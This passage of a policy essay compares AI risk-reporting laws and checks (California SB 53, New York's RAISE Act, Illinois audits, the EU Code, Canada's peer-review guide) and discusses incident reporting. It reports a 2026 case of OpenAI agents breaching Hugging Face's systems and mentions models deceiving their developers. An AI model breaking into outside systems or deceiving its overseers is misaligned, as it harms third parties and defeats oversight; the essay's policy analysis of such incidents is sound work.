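Delaney proposes one reporting standard that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. The case for it is strong because the states define the risk identically, so writing separate summaries gives a company extra work without adding information. A shared format would also let officials compare companies. However, a standard acceptable to everybody could end up requiring only what the least demanding law requires. The states could make this less likely by treating the shared format as a minimum and adding their own questions.

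### Checks before release

Most of the laws leave open whether anyone tests the answers. Company staff can test them first, and they have the best access to records and unpublished results. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four jobs: owning a risk, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, giving assurance that the process works, and overseeing all of this. Signatories must also give the people in these jobs enough money, staff, information and computing power.

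In the résumé developer's case, the head of the product might be responsible for the risk of age bias. A risk team would help with the tests and monitor the results. An internal auditor would check whether the team ran the tests and report directly to a board committee. If the head of the product also decides what the auditor may see, the arrangement has failed. Even a good internal auditor depends on the company for a salary and may share colleagues' assumptions about what needs testing.

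The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells departments to have experts from outside the project review any system at impact Level II or above. Systems at Levels II and III need at least one expert, and those at Level IV need at least two, who write separate reports. Reviewers should normally have five years' experience in a relevant technical or ethical field, and the guide allows one to three months for the review.

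The reviewer first compares the questionnaire's answers with the other documents to confirm the impact level. If an answer looks wrong, the review stops until the department has dealt with it. The reviewer then looks at data, fairness, privacy, security and several other subjects. Before the system goes into use, the department publishes the review, or a plain summary if secrecy prevents full publication.

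The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest, although it allows fair payment, and it warns departments against reviewing each other's work in turn, since each would have a reason to be lenient. One weakness is that reviewers need not repeat the department's tests, so they may approve a bias figure that is consistent with every document and still wrong. Another is that review depends on the questionnaire score, so a department can treat its unknown answers as low-risk, score itself at Level I, and avoid the expert who would have questioned those answers. Reviewing a random sample of Level I projects would be a cheap remedy for the second weakness.

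Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside auditor. A large developer must hire one every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

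The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially met the law's requirements, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Because the developer sets its own limits, the auditor could correctly report full compliance even if the model is dangerous. When a developer has "passed an independent audit", it helps to check whether the auditor repeated any risk tests or only confirmed that the developer had done them.

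Audits also require independent experts, who are in short supply. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 contained an audit duty but postponed it until 2030 so that the new auditing industry could grow. The final law has no such duty. The shortage of experts also shows in research on the subject. People who worked on *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report about putting SB 53 into practice, have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

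The federal government wants auditors sooner. On 29 September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

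The companies would therefore choose their auditors up to a month before the minimum standards are final. The early start could help if auditors use the time to learn how each company works, but it would do harm if the first contracts let the companies decide what the auditors may examine. Because the commitments are voluntary, it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the date.

A regulator has powers that an auditor lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a general-purpose model and order its recall. The July amendment also gave the AI Office a larger part in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Whether the Commission can use these powers depends on its staff, because a regulator without technical staff can check little more than whether every box on a form has been filled in. In July 2025 the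 drafters of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and complained that nobody there was assigned to monitor frontier AI.

### The Hugging Face incident

All these people examine what a developer expects to happen. The results after release provide a separate check, but only if someone records them and compares them with the form. OpenAI's forecasts of how often ChatGPT would misbehave were checked against such results.

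In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI breached the model-sharing website Hugging Face. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified authorities in the EU. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, uses the case to show how little the current rules guarantee. The incident led to a limited, voluntary investigation, which produced some concrete lessons but left important questions open.

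The wording of SB 53 makes the officials' view easy to understand. A "critical safety incident" can be any of four things:

- access to a model's weights, or a change to or theft of them, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke it

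An agent can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions if nobody is hurt and the agent does not deceive its own developer in this way. The legislature chose this narrow definition, and the California State Assembly's analysis records that amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The EU's Code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is injured.

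Harm is a reasonable test for deciding whom to compensate. It is a poor test for deciding whether a risk estimate was right. Suppose a developer is 90 percent sure that its agents break into an outside computer in one task per million, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the true rate is one in 10,000. The agents complete 10,000 tasks and there is one break-in, which does no damage. At the lower rate, the chance of exactly one break-in was about 1 percent. At the higher rate it was about 37 percent. The probability of the higher rate is now

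(0.10 × 0.37) ÷ (0.10 × 0.37 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.80

One harmless event has raised the estimated risk from 10 to 80 percent. Under a law that requires reports only of injuries, the developer could keep this to itself and leave the 10 percent estimate on the form.

The incident also shows that a developer filling in a form may list harms to users, customers and the public but overlook a company that never agreed to deal with its agents. Barrett and colleagues' heading for other organisations would cover Hugging Face, but only if the developer considered what its agents could reach as well as what customers would ask them to do.

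Several of GovAI's proposals would help correct this. It wants developers to report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and wants independent investigations of the serious ones. Developers would have to keep specified records, and an agent's actions would be easier to trace to whoever is responsible. GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours for companies that report early, and checking that they have made the repairs they promised.

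Even without new laws, a developer can specify which incidents will make it reopen its form. Signatories to the Code already have to take serious incidents into account and may have to repeat the full assessment. The state laws require a developer to describe in its framework how it responds to critical incidents and which criteria, if any, trigger updates to the framework, but the developer chooses those criteria.

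A useful trigger for reviewing a risk estimate would be any event that the form rated as unlikely, whether it involved the developer's own model or a similar one, and whether or not it caused harm. For the résumé model, this could be a court ruling against one employer, or an audit finding that older applicants lose interviews twice as often as predicted. The developer would then report the old estimate, the event and the new estimate together. If it left the estimate unchanged, it would have to explain why.

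### Public reports and confidential filing

The public learned of the recent incidents GovAI discusses from independent researchers, AI companies, government evaluators and the companies that the agents had breached. Several places already had compulsory reporting systems, so confidential filing evidently does not ensure that outsiders hear about a problem. Outsiders may also learn little after a report is filed, because California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public records requests. California will publish anonymized, combined information about incidents each year from 2027. New York will start similar reports in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

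Because so few companies are covered, anonymising the reports may remove most of the useful information. If officials receive three reports in a year and one concerns a famous break-in, readers will recognise the company from almost any detail. Officials would then have to omit the detail or let the company be identified.

Some facts should still stay private, such as details that would help an attacker. The three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe, as far as possible, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the original for five years. An investigator can later compare the original with the public version.

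In Illinois, the auditor may read everything it reasonably needs, but the law allows the developer to send the state a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor, a private firm that the developer pays, may therefore know more about the developer than the agency that is supposed to supervise it.

The case for secrecy is weak for most social harms. A confidential filing cannot help employers choose between recruitment products or help applicants complain. The developer of the résumé model could publish its error rates, ranges and main assumptions, but share its bias test questions only with the auditor so that nobody trains a model to pass the test.

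### Whether checking is worth the cost

Developers object that they have to satisfy several governments at once. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS, a Washington research institute, compares the laws and proposals up to June 2026 and hopes that a federal law could replace the differing state rules and reduce the burden. It also finds that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirror what the industry already does. If so, the published reports should mostly add little to the largest companies' costs, and the public should not expect to learn much more from them.

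An outside check is easier to justify when an error would affect many people. Suppose one developer in ten seriously underestimates its model's bias, and each such mistake leads to 11,000 more lost interviews. An independent test costs $50,000 and catches four out of five of these mistakes in time. On average, each test saves 880 interviews, at about $57 each. If only three small firms used the product, the cost per interview could easily be a hundred times higher.

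The developer pays the $50,000 for the test while applicants get nearly all the benefit, so the developer may skip it even when it is well worth running. This is the best argument for making some checks compulsory, and it applies to hiring as much as to weapons, but it doesn't justify an expensive audit of every answer. A regulator could require full outside tests for widely used models, check a random sample of the others, and concentrate on the few answers that could change a decision.

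The cost falls further if recruitment firms share a test of the underlying model. The EU's Code similarly does not require signatories to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and it allows simpler procedures for smaller companies. The saving is real only if somebody notices when an earlier result no longer applies. After a break-in or a sudden change in an error rate, the developer should have to show that the earlier test still applies before reusing its result.
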